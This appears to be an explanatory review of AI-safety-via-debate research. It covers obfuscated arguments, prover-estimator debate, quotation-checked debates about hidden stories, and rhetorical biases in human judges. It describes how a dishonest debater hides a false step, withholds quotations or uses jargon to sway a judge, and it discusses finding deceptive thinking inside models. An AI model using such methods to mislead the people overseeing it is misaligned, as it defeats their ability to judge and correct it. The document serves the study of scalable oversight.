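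The most important difference is that policy debaters answer in person, so they can often guess where a question is leading and choose a convenient meaning. A saved copy can't do this because it has no knowledge of the later debate. Policy debaters also use cross-examination to argue about how the judge should evaluate the round. That could take the discussion away from the disputed claim, which the copy-based version is supposed to prevent.

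Two other former debaters replied that human competitions are more useful for showing how AI debate could go wrong. One said that debaters learn to speak very fast and misuse buzzwords because judges reward it. The other, who now works on AI debate, added that human teams must present their whole case in their opening speeches, whereas debate theory is mostly about arguments too large to set out in full. These are good reasons not to copy the whole format, but they don't show that brief, direct questioning would be useless.

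### Inspecting the debater

In 2020, Hubinger analysed a proposal that goes much further. Debaters could cross-examine earlier versions of each other and inspect each other's internals with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing. A debater could win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking inside its opponent.

Here the debate produces evidence about the debater itself, which suits Hubinger's purpose of finding out whether a model is safe to use. If Alice finds that Bob is planning something catastrophic, the developer needs to know, whatever the two were debating. But the finding doesn't tell the judge whether water spills out of the tub. In self-play, it also doesn't favor Alice, because she is a copy of the same model.

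Evidence that Bob doesn't believe his own argument would be more relevant, although the model could still be wrong about icebergs. But in Hubinger's version, the second debater has to defend the second most probable answer, so it has to argue for things it doesn't believe. Hubinger doubts there is an easy way to rule out dangerous deception while allowing this kind of deception.

He also sees a problem with training. The debaters have to learn how to inspect another model, what to look for, and that finding it wins debates. To give them examples of deception to catch, developers might have to produce the kind of deceptive models they are trying to avoid. If the tools did work, the developer could withdraw a model that Alice showed to be dangerous and, separately, still have the judge decide about the iceberg from the arguments.

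## When neither debater can locate the error

Narrowing worked in the debate about primes because the honest debater could see which half of the range contained the miscount. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither debater can find the false step, even though both know the conclusion is false. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

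### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Nobody knows a practical way to find those primes, but a quick test shows that they exist. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

Alice claims that RSA-2048 has a prime factor smaller than itself. She reports that it fails a primality test, and she defends the test in two steps, first that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies any number that fails the test isn't prime. Bob denies that RSA-2048 has such a factor. He picks a number X and argues, also in two steps, that there is no such factor below X and none above it.

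Alice knows that at least one of Bob's steps is false, but she can't tell which. If she could tell, she would be able to factor the number. The smaller prime is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so picking the right half of the remaining range about 1,024 times in a row would lead her to it. If she guesses, her chance of picking the right half even ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

Bob can likewise say that a step in Alice's proof must be wrong, though he doesn't know which. Every step in Alice's proof is correct, but almost every step in Bob's argument is correct too, so the judge would need to check an enormous number of steps to notice a difference.

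Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Alice could explain that finding a mistake in her proof is much easier than factoring the number, so Bob's failure to find one is good evidence that there isn't one. They worry more about arguments that look less suspicious, and point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

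Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. Bob starts with the answer he has to defend and looks for a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must support his answer if the judge accepts it. Bob argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer. He then defends each of those two statements in the same way.

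In formal logic, the recipe hides the error perfectly. Let F be a false claim, and let A be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. Bob makes two statements:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of Bob's two statements, "A" and "if A, then F", is false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, Bob's first statement is false, and logicians count the "if" statement as true. Alice knows that F is false, but she can't tell which statement is false unless she also knows whether A is true. Bob can split both statements again with new fifty-fifty claims, which gives four statements with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and each has less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

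The researchers could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, as far as they could tell. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and reading every step seemed to be the only way to find it.

Judges can't identify these arguments by their length, because honest arguments can be just as long. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. On the final steps, the debaters' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favor the honest debater. Such small differences matter when every step has to be right. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be correct, there is a 74% chance that all of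 them are, but that chance falls to 29% if each step is 96% likely to be correct.

The researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, so the flaws may be easier to find than they seemed to the people who wrote them. But an expert who finds a flaw, or only suspects one, still has to convince the judge.

### Back to whom to believe

Barnes and Christiano's finding suggests that obfuscation makes credibility attacks matter again, though they weren't writing about such attacks. In a narrowed debate, Alice can point to a step that the judge can check instead of just saying "Bob is wrong." In an obfuscated debate, she can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. Bob can say that too, so the judge has two assurances to compare and may well decide by asking who seems more honest or more expert.

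The remedies discussed so far don't help much. Alice can't expose a lie, because each step of Bob's argument is very probably true and he doesn't have to lie about any of them. Cross-examination doesn't help if his argument uses every term consistently. A rule against unsupported accusations would penalize Alice even though her accusation is correct.

A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers replied that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons may be hard to defend. A physicist might know from solving many problems that one approach tends to get messy. To accept that, the judge would have to trust the physicist's experience, so the physicist's credibility would again be at issue.

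A fixed rule could spare the judge from comparing the debaters, but the obvious rules have drawbacks. If the judge accepts every argument until somebody points to a flaw, the judge must accept both Alice's argument and Bob's, which Buhl and colleagues describe as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. A judge who instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent says it probably contains a mistake will reject sound arguments too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

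### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which nobody has to find the hidden flaw. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims that are supposed to establish it.
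3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and the prover breaks it down in turn.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns rewards by predicting the estimator's mistakes. Suppose the estimator gives a claim 40%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%. If the prover predicted that 40% was too low, it gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight for that round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover predicted "too high", it loses that amount instead, and if it predicted "about right", neither side gains. The last round works the same way but uses the person's verdict instead of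 the implied probability. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator gives the prover's answer a high probability.

Hiding an error no longer helps the prover. Suppose the prover falsely claims that a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that each range contains none. Both debaters can determine that one range contains a factor, but neither can identify which one. Under the older rules, the opponent had to pick that range. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true.

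If the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range is empty and loses 0.9 in the other case. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also yields zero on average. The prover could divide the range into ten again, but each smaller range then has just a 1% chance of containing the factor, and the same calculation applies.

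The estimator's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Ten independent subclaims at 90% each would have a 35% chance of all being true, but the estimator knows that at least one is false. It is therefore allowed to make its probabilities depend on earlier subclaims, and it gives the tenth 0% if the first nine are true. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested such conditional answers for debaters who know that two claims can't both be true but don't know which is false.

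In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice said that one of Bob's steps was wrong but that she didn't know which, and this did not help her case. An estimator can make the same claim by assigning probabilities to the steps, without being penalized.

The format also leaves little room for credibility attacks. The estimator gives only probabilities, so it can't insult the prover. The prover could write an insult into a subclaim, but its reward depends on the estimator's probabilities and on the person's verdict on one final claim. The wording of that claim could still sway the person, so the protocol doesn't remove the problem entirely.

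### The guarantees and the stability condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful. The prover must know the correct answer to every subclaim it uses, and its argument must be "stable", meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the main claim.

They also prove that a prover who often answers wrongly can't do as well against the right estimator, even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator gives its best response, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly, provided it has stable arguments it understands.

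Stability protects an honest prover from a dishonest estimator. Suppose a claim is certainly true and rests on 12 subclaims, all of which must be true. The estimator could assign 88% to the claim and 99% to each subclaim. These probabilities would be consistent, and each subclaim's would be off by so little that the prover would gain almost nothing by challenging it.

| What the claim needs | Largest error if each subclaim is off by 1 point |
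|---|---|
| All 12 subclaims are true | 12 points |
| More than half of the 12 are true, and in fact 8 are | 4 points |

In the second row, the result changes only if at least two of the eight true subclaims come out false. On average, 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 of them do, so this can happen at most 0.08 / 2 = 4% of the time.

ρ (rho) is the factor by which an error can grow from the subclaims to the claim. It is 12 in the first row and 4 in the second. The 2025 version of the paper required errors to shrink at every level. A July 2026 revision, which corrects a mistake in the earlier main theorem, allows them to grow by a limited factor.

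This factor strongly affects how many debates training requires. Developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates, each with *d* rounds, before they see a useful difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and about 250,000 when ρ is 12. A ρ of 12 is no improvement on challenging one of the 12 subclaims at random in every round.

The growing weights also protect an honest prover from an estimator that lies in an early round. The estimator must either keep lying until the person's verdict exposes the lie, or start telling the truth and contradict its earlier number. In both cases, the honest prover later gains more than it lost earlier.

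The guarantees concern average rewards, so the judge can still get individual debates wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to train one, because the procedure that constructs the estimator needs the correct answers. The computation the estimator requires grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so the prover can use only a few at a time.

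### Whether real arguments are stable

Many arguments fail the stability condition. A mathematical proof is wrong if any essential step is wrong, and the long physics arguments had the same weakness. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

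Voting is best suited to stabilizing arguments about claims with several independent pieces of evidence. If three pieces each have a 90% chance of pointing to the right answer, a majority of them will do so about 97% of the time. But if all three rely on the same study, an error in it could mislead them all, and the chance is still only 90%. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so somebody has to establish it another way. Otherwise, a developer who relies on voting to make arguments stable could reward wrong answers, which matters for safety as well as usefulness.

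Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims based on noisy evidence. This seems sensible where the two kinds of claim separate cleanly. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, so their failures don't prove that stable arguments were unavailable.

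The protocol also depends on what the debaters know. Irving explained in the comments that the prover and estimator should be the same model or similar ones, as in self-play. The prover also has to know the answers to its own subclaims, but a model that has learned from experience to recognize correct answers may not be able to break its judgment into smaller claims it is equally sure of.

Another commenter asked what would happen if people consistently rated claims with negative sentiment as improbable. The prover could then choose subclaims that exploit this bias, and the estimator would have to disagree with the person or contradict itself. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big problem.

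### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first complete test of the protocol. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, to debate answers to reading-comprehension questions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge.

The models learned very little. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. The larger models didn't clearly improve either. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned each a probability close to 50%.

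Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale, and that models may not learn the behaviour a game rewards in theory. The second point is reasonable, but this experiment can't rule out scale as the cause. Their largest model trained for only 120 iterations, and the judges' verdicts were noisy. They also trained the estimator to match those verdicts instead of rewarding it through the debate, so they didn't test the incentives the protocol gives the estimator.

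The experiment also doesn't show whether the protocol stops obfuscation. The debates were short, and the researchers didn't plant hidden errors or measure how often provers hid errors. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues doesn't test this protocol, because its critic gave no probabilities.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, suggested a more direct way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. They could read the textbook's proof, but the judge couldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

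## Checking quotations instead of trusting the debaters

In Pfau's proposed debate, the judge never sees the textbook page that would settle the question. Other experiments also hide the evidence from the judge, but they let the debaters reveal small pieces of it and verify that those pieces are genuine, so the judge doesn't have to trust the debaters about what the pieces say. The debaters can still mislead the judge by choosing which pieces to show and by misdescribing what the pieces mean.

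### Pixels nobody can fake

Irving and colleagues tested an extreme version in 2018 with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit that is hidden from the judge. One names it correctly and the other names a wrong digit, then they take turns revealing one pixel until the judge has seen four or six. The debaters can't say anything else, so they can't insult each other or misreport the picture, but a dishonest debater can still pick pixels that make a 5 look like an 8.

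The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to evaluate them. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

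Part of this gain may come from the rules, because the judge had to choose among ten digits with random pixels but only between the debaters' two named digits in the debate. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong ones. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These rates are probably a fairer measure of what well-chosen pixels add. The drop also shows how much a liar gains by not committing to one answer, an advantage that cross-examination is supposed to remove.

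Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Debates about texts have the same problem, because a debater can't use a quotation to show that a story never mentions something.

In the cat-and-dog game, each debater can reveal only one pixel, but this limit is less restrictive because they can also talk. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that she is right, so the possibility of a check can deter lies even when no pixel is revealed. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

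### Debates about a hidden story

In text debates, researchers used a story instead of a picture. The main experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters read the whole story and defend different answers, one of which is correct. The judge sees little or none of the story and can't answer from general knowledge because the events are fictional.

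Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave model debaters a tool for checking quotations. A debater marks the words it claims to be quoting, and a program searches the story for them. The judge sees the quotation marked as verified if the program finds a direct match, and as unverified otherwise. The researchers instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations.

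Suppose the hidden text were a notice from the passport office. If the notice said six weeks, Bob couldn't get a verified mark for a sentence promising two. Alice wouldn't have to convince the judge that Bob invents things, because the mark would show that the notice doesn't contain his sentence. (It wouldn't show that he had lied, since a miscopied word also prevents a match.)

Checking quotations also lets a debater say that her opponent hasn't quoted anything to support his claim, which the judge can confirm in the transcript. This is better than saying that he makes things up. For example, one debate that Michael and colleagues published was about what gave a character, Starre, the right to claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted a line saying that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater said that Starre's grandfather had bought it for her, and that Starre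 was lying in the line the honest debater had quoted.

The honest debater pointed out that none of the opponent's quotations showed a purchase. The judge asked for evidence of the purchase and of Starre's lie, received neither, and assigned 99% probability to the correct answer. The dishonest debater's attempt to discredit a witness in the story failed because that accusation also needed a supporting quotation.

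### From no benefit to a clear one

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large when that answer was wrong.

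The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the snippets, and 71.7% when they had both the snippets and the arguments. The snippets helped, but the arguments had no clear benefit.

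Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues think the mistrust was reasonable. But a judge who ignores every argument also ignores the honest ones, so the dishonest writers in effect discredited both sides.

A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested whether it helps to let the writers answer each other in a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges, chosen from 32 for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% after the counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% with the snippets alone. The difference wasn't significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain didn't reveal a benefit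 either.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this, because the researchers rated both sides' arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. The questions may explain some of it. When one answer was plainly false, its defenders took facts out of context or lied, and were at a strong disadvantage. But the two sides were more evenly matched on questions that were open to debate, such as those about a story's mood.

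Michael and colleagues changed the format much more. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, up to 250 of the 750 characters in each speech. The website highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and listed them in story order. Judges could question the debaters and ask for more rounds. They received both speeches of a round together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have identified them.

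Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with a single adviser. Few judges leaned strongly either way before the debate began. The result is encouraging but fragile, because the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and the researchers ran the consultancies later, with a somewhat different mix of people. The p-value stayed just below the usual 0.05 threshold when they adjusted for who was judging.

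When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 only 13% of the time, so an opponent had fewer successful lies to expose.

Khan and colleagues then found a clear benefit with model debaters. Their debates lasted three rounds, with a strict length limit. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo using "best-of-16" sampling, in which the model drafts 16 versions of an argument and a second model picks the one it rates most likely to persuade the judge. The second model had access to neither the story nor the correct answer. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

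| Debaters and judges | What the judge sees of the story | Correct with debate | Correct without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers, human judges (2022, two turns) | All of it, for up to five minutes | 72% | 75% with snippets only |
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| GPT-4, human judges (2023) | Quotations only | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
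| GPT-4 Turbo, human judges (2024) | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |
| GPT-4 Turbo, model judges (2024) | Quotations only | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% with no help |

Khan and colleagues also compared more and less persuasive debaters, in a tournament among 20 versions of four models with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Defending the correct answer gave debaters an advantage that grew as they became more persuasive, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were better at winning. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence that debaters who are better at winning can also help judges find the truth, but picking the best of 16 drafts optimizes a model for winning much less than training it on thousands of verdicts would.

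### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues didn't. In Michael and colleagues' study, debates could always continue for another round, so a liar always risked exposure. The judges could ask questions. They also couldn't read the story, so they had to pay attention to the debaters, whereas judges who can skim the text may learn more from that than from the arguments.

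The two studies also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared snippets and arguments with snippets alone, which isolates the effect of the arguments. Michael and colleagues had no judges who saw only the quotations, so the benefit they found could have come from the passages an opponent chose to reveal rather than from the debaters' arguments.

Some of their other results support this. Judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultancies lasted longer and consultants quoted more of the story per round (402 characters, against 362 for the two debaters combined). In 52% of the consultancies with wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent supplies the passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out.

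Consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024, so the ten-point gaps in both studies are less impressive. Carro and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate helps people correct their judgments but doesn't help weaker models do so, which is a reason not to generalize from the 76% for model judges.

The experiments also test only one kind of expertise, which is having read a text that the judge hasn't. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so a few passages could usually settle the question. They expect debates about computer programs to need a way of running the code, and debates about unsettled science might need new experiments. An expert relying on intuition built up from many examples may have no passage to quote.

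### What a genuine quotation can leave out

A checker confirms that a quotation appears in the text, but the debater may still misinterpret it or leave out a following sentence that changes its meaning.

In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans, and GPT-4 argued both sides of a debate about why. The correct answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, but it has a strong quotation to support it. Pashkov says, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Both debaters kept quoting this line for opposite answers, until the judge complained that the debate was going in circles.

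The human debate on this question went better. The honest debater quoted later passages, in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the Cubans are arrested. The judge ended 99% sure of the correct answer.

In the human consultancy, no opponent was there to quote those passages. The judge asked the consultant, who was defending the wrong answer, for any evidence against it. The consultant quoted part of the report of the arrest, then claimed to have run out of space and left out the next few lines, where the Cubans complain that a fat little Russian framed them. The judge suspected that something was missing but still finished with 60% confidence in the wrong answer.

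A careful judge can sometimes find such a gap. In another consultancy, about a story called *Muck Man*, the question was what people mainly gained by becoming "changelings", whose bodies doctors alter for life on other planets. The consultant defended the answer "superhuman powers". Each quotation was numbered to show its position in the story, and the judge asked for all the text between two of these positions. The consultant quoted the words before and after one clause but left out the clause itself. The judge insisted on seeing it, and it said that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling.

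The judge ended 90% sure of the correct answer, that changelings did efficient labor for shorter prison sentences, and remarked that the consultant's "dodginess around the quotes" hadn't helped. The judge's attack on the consultant's conduct was sound, and it led back to the disputed claim because the missing words were evidence about it. But the consultant didn't reveal them until the eighth speech, whereas an opponent could have quoted them in the first round. Michael and colleagues say this kind of success was unusual.

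A quotation can't prove that something is missing from a text. In an example from the two-turn experiment, the honest writer had to show that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to its masters and not to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the opponent said that the masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues" and called the honest argument deceptive. The judges in that experiment could search the story, but a judge who saw only quotations would have to rely on the opponent's failure to quote a passage that mentions bounty hunters.

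### Reading dishonesty from quotations

Michael and colleagues met regularly with their participants to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and kept notes on the strategies people had learned. When a judge asked a dishonest consultant for evidence on the other side, the consultant could say that the story contained none. But acting compliant could also help, especially if the judge was becoming suspicious. Judges were therefore advised not to believe debaters just for engaging with their questions.

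The notes recommend requests that are harder for a consultant to satisfy just by being polite. Judges could specify the positions of the passages they wanted, or choose parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. They could ask for evidence against the other answer, because "it's not in the story" is a less useful reply to that request. They could also describe how the story might support the other answer, which made consultants search harder for passages to disprove it and gave the judge more chances to catch a lie.

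According to the notes, very few quotations, or quotations unrelated to the argument, are signs of dishonesty in AI debaters, because the models were "bad at spin". Asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story could also make it reveal the correct answer. These tips describe one model from 2023 and would be risky as general rules, since human consultants who defended wrong answers quoted a lot and still fooled many judges.

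A judge who looks for quotations also gives debaters a reason to add more. In the one-turn experiment, each extra snippet made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it accompanied. Suspicion can also hurt honest debaters. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but in only 74% where it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can decide once they catch a clumsy lie, but may never stop doubting if they don't find one.

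Judges can also overlook a quotation that a debater has already given. In the human debate about *The Cool War*, the judge at first found the honest debater "a little sketchy" for not mentioning weapons and put 70% on the wrong answer, even though the debater's first quotation had mentioned small arms. The judge apologized after the debater pointed this out, but a one-round debate would probably have ended with the wrong verdict.

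### True accusations and wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues classified the causes of wrong verdicts but had no category for accusations between debaters. Their published transcripts contain several accusations of this kind. Most of the examples below come from transcripts the researchers picked because they were interesting, so they can't show how common such accusations are.

In a randomly chosen debate about the story *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater misread the text and said some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter. The opponent wrote "B lied" and quoted a sentence placing them on Mars. The honest debater admitted the mistake and explained that it made little difference to the question, which was about the meaning of the story's title. The opponent conceded having no direct evidence that the aliens planned to hold the hero for ransom, which was part of the answer the opponent was defending.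 The judge still put 90% on the opponent's answer, mainly because the honest debater had been caught in "a flat-out lie".

The case in which an honest debater lied went much the same way. The question was whether an officer named Perat trusted a woman named Evelyn or was manipulating her. The honest debater defended the correct answer, that he trusted her, but falsely claimed that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father. Each side accused the other of lying, and the judge sensibly asked for quotations to settle who fired the gun. The opponent's quotations were better, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer.

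In both debates, the quotations exposed a false statement. But after checking an accusation, the judge still has to decide how much it should count. The judge could have asked whether the corrected fact changed the answer. Correcting the emeralds' location from Jupiter to Mars doesn't explain the joke in the title. The shooting was more relevant to the dispute about Evelyn and Perat, since the opponent argued that Perat had manipulated her into it, but proof that she fired the gun doesn't show that he made her do it.

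A judge in a third debate came closer to this. The question asked for two doctors' specialties. The story gives them as medicine and surgery, but the choices were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", so both were wrong. The debater assigned "Blood, Brain" told the judge so, with quotations, and correctly accused the other side of lying about how the doctors divided their work. The judge still put 60% on "Unknown", the official answer, because nobody had shown that the second doctor specialized in brains.

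## How rhetoric and prior belief sway human judges

In the quotation experiments, judges could check what a story said and still choose the wrong answer because they had caught the honest debater in a mistake. Judges may also respond to how a debater presents the evidence and to their own prior beliefs. Some debate prompts explicitly ask for persuasion, as when Carro and colleagues told their model debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric".

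In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how rhetoric affects human verdicts when the facts stay almost the same.

### Four ways to argue the same case

The Brown University researchers started with four short detective stories. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, and one clue is that her pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. One model debater accuses Fiona and another accuses the colonel. The judges read the debate without seeing the story.

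Each debater speaks three times, first describing the events, then accusing a suspect, then answering the other side. The researchers planned the facts and conclusion of each speech, and a model wrote the wording. For each story they made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In an altered debate, one side used one of four techniques in its accusation and its answer, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The side accusing the real culprit used the technique in half of the altered debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the rest.

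| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made one point the starting point of the case and kept returning to it | 9.2 points |
| Verbosity | Added another supporting reason, with its own facts | 11.1 points |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of bad argument, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 points |

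In the researchers' example of jargon, a witness's small mistake about time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".

The analysis covers 369 people recruited online. Each judged one debate and could earn a $0.50 bonus by picking the side that accused the real culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No technique had a significant effect by itself. Only about 75 people judged debates with each technique, so even the interval for verbosity, which had the largest effect, ran from −0.8 to 22.3 points. The small differences between techniques could easily be due to chance.

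The 8.6-point figure comes from comparing altered debates with each other. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that gap is 8.6 points. The effect looks less even when compared with the plain debates, in which judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Using a technique didn't seem to help the first speaker, but it raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that every debater gains 8.6 points by using jargon.

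### What the 8.6 points leave out

Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the debater using the technique and moved none away. Otherwise, they regenerated it. The result therefore comes from rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and an average attempt would probably have less effect. But training also selects whatever moves the judge, so the screened debates may be more like a trained debater's than unscreened ones would be. They instructed their models to use the techniques and didn't test whether training would produce them.

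A more verbose argument can also contain more evidence. If a debater adds a second reason to suspect the colonel, a sensible judge might well become slightly more suspicious.

A more serious limit is that the opponent never replied to the technique. Its speeches were the same as in the plain debate, so nobody told the judge that a "localized temporal inconsistency" was just a small mistake about time. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can influence judgments even when the other side has a chance to respond, but in their debates the other side could respond only to the accusation, not to its inflated wording. Debate relies on opponents to point out such wording, and this study doesn't show how well that works.

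The debates also helped judges very little. Based on the published figures, judges were right in about 51% of the plain debates, compared with 50% for guessing. Human judges reached 84% with human debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, but they could ask questions and see verified quotations, which the detective judges could not. Rhetoric probably matters most when the arguments leave a judge undecided, so its effect could be smaller in a debate that a single passage can settle.

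None of the four techniques was an attack on the other debater's character. The closest was the "genetic fallacy", one of the seven fallacies, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. In the researchers' courtroom example, a forensic procedure is dismissed because insurers funded the laboratory that developed it. This attacks the source of the evidence rather than the opponent. The researchers' quality check would also have removed openly abusive debaters. A model gave each side one to five points for each of six qualities, including respectful conduct, and a side needed 27 of 30 points to pass. A side that got one point for conduct could reach only 26.

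### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where the figures were 75% and 32%.

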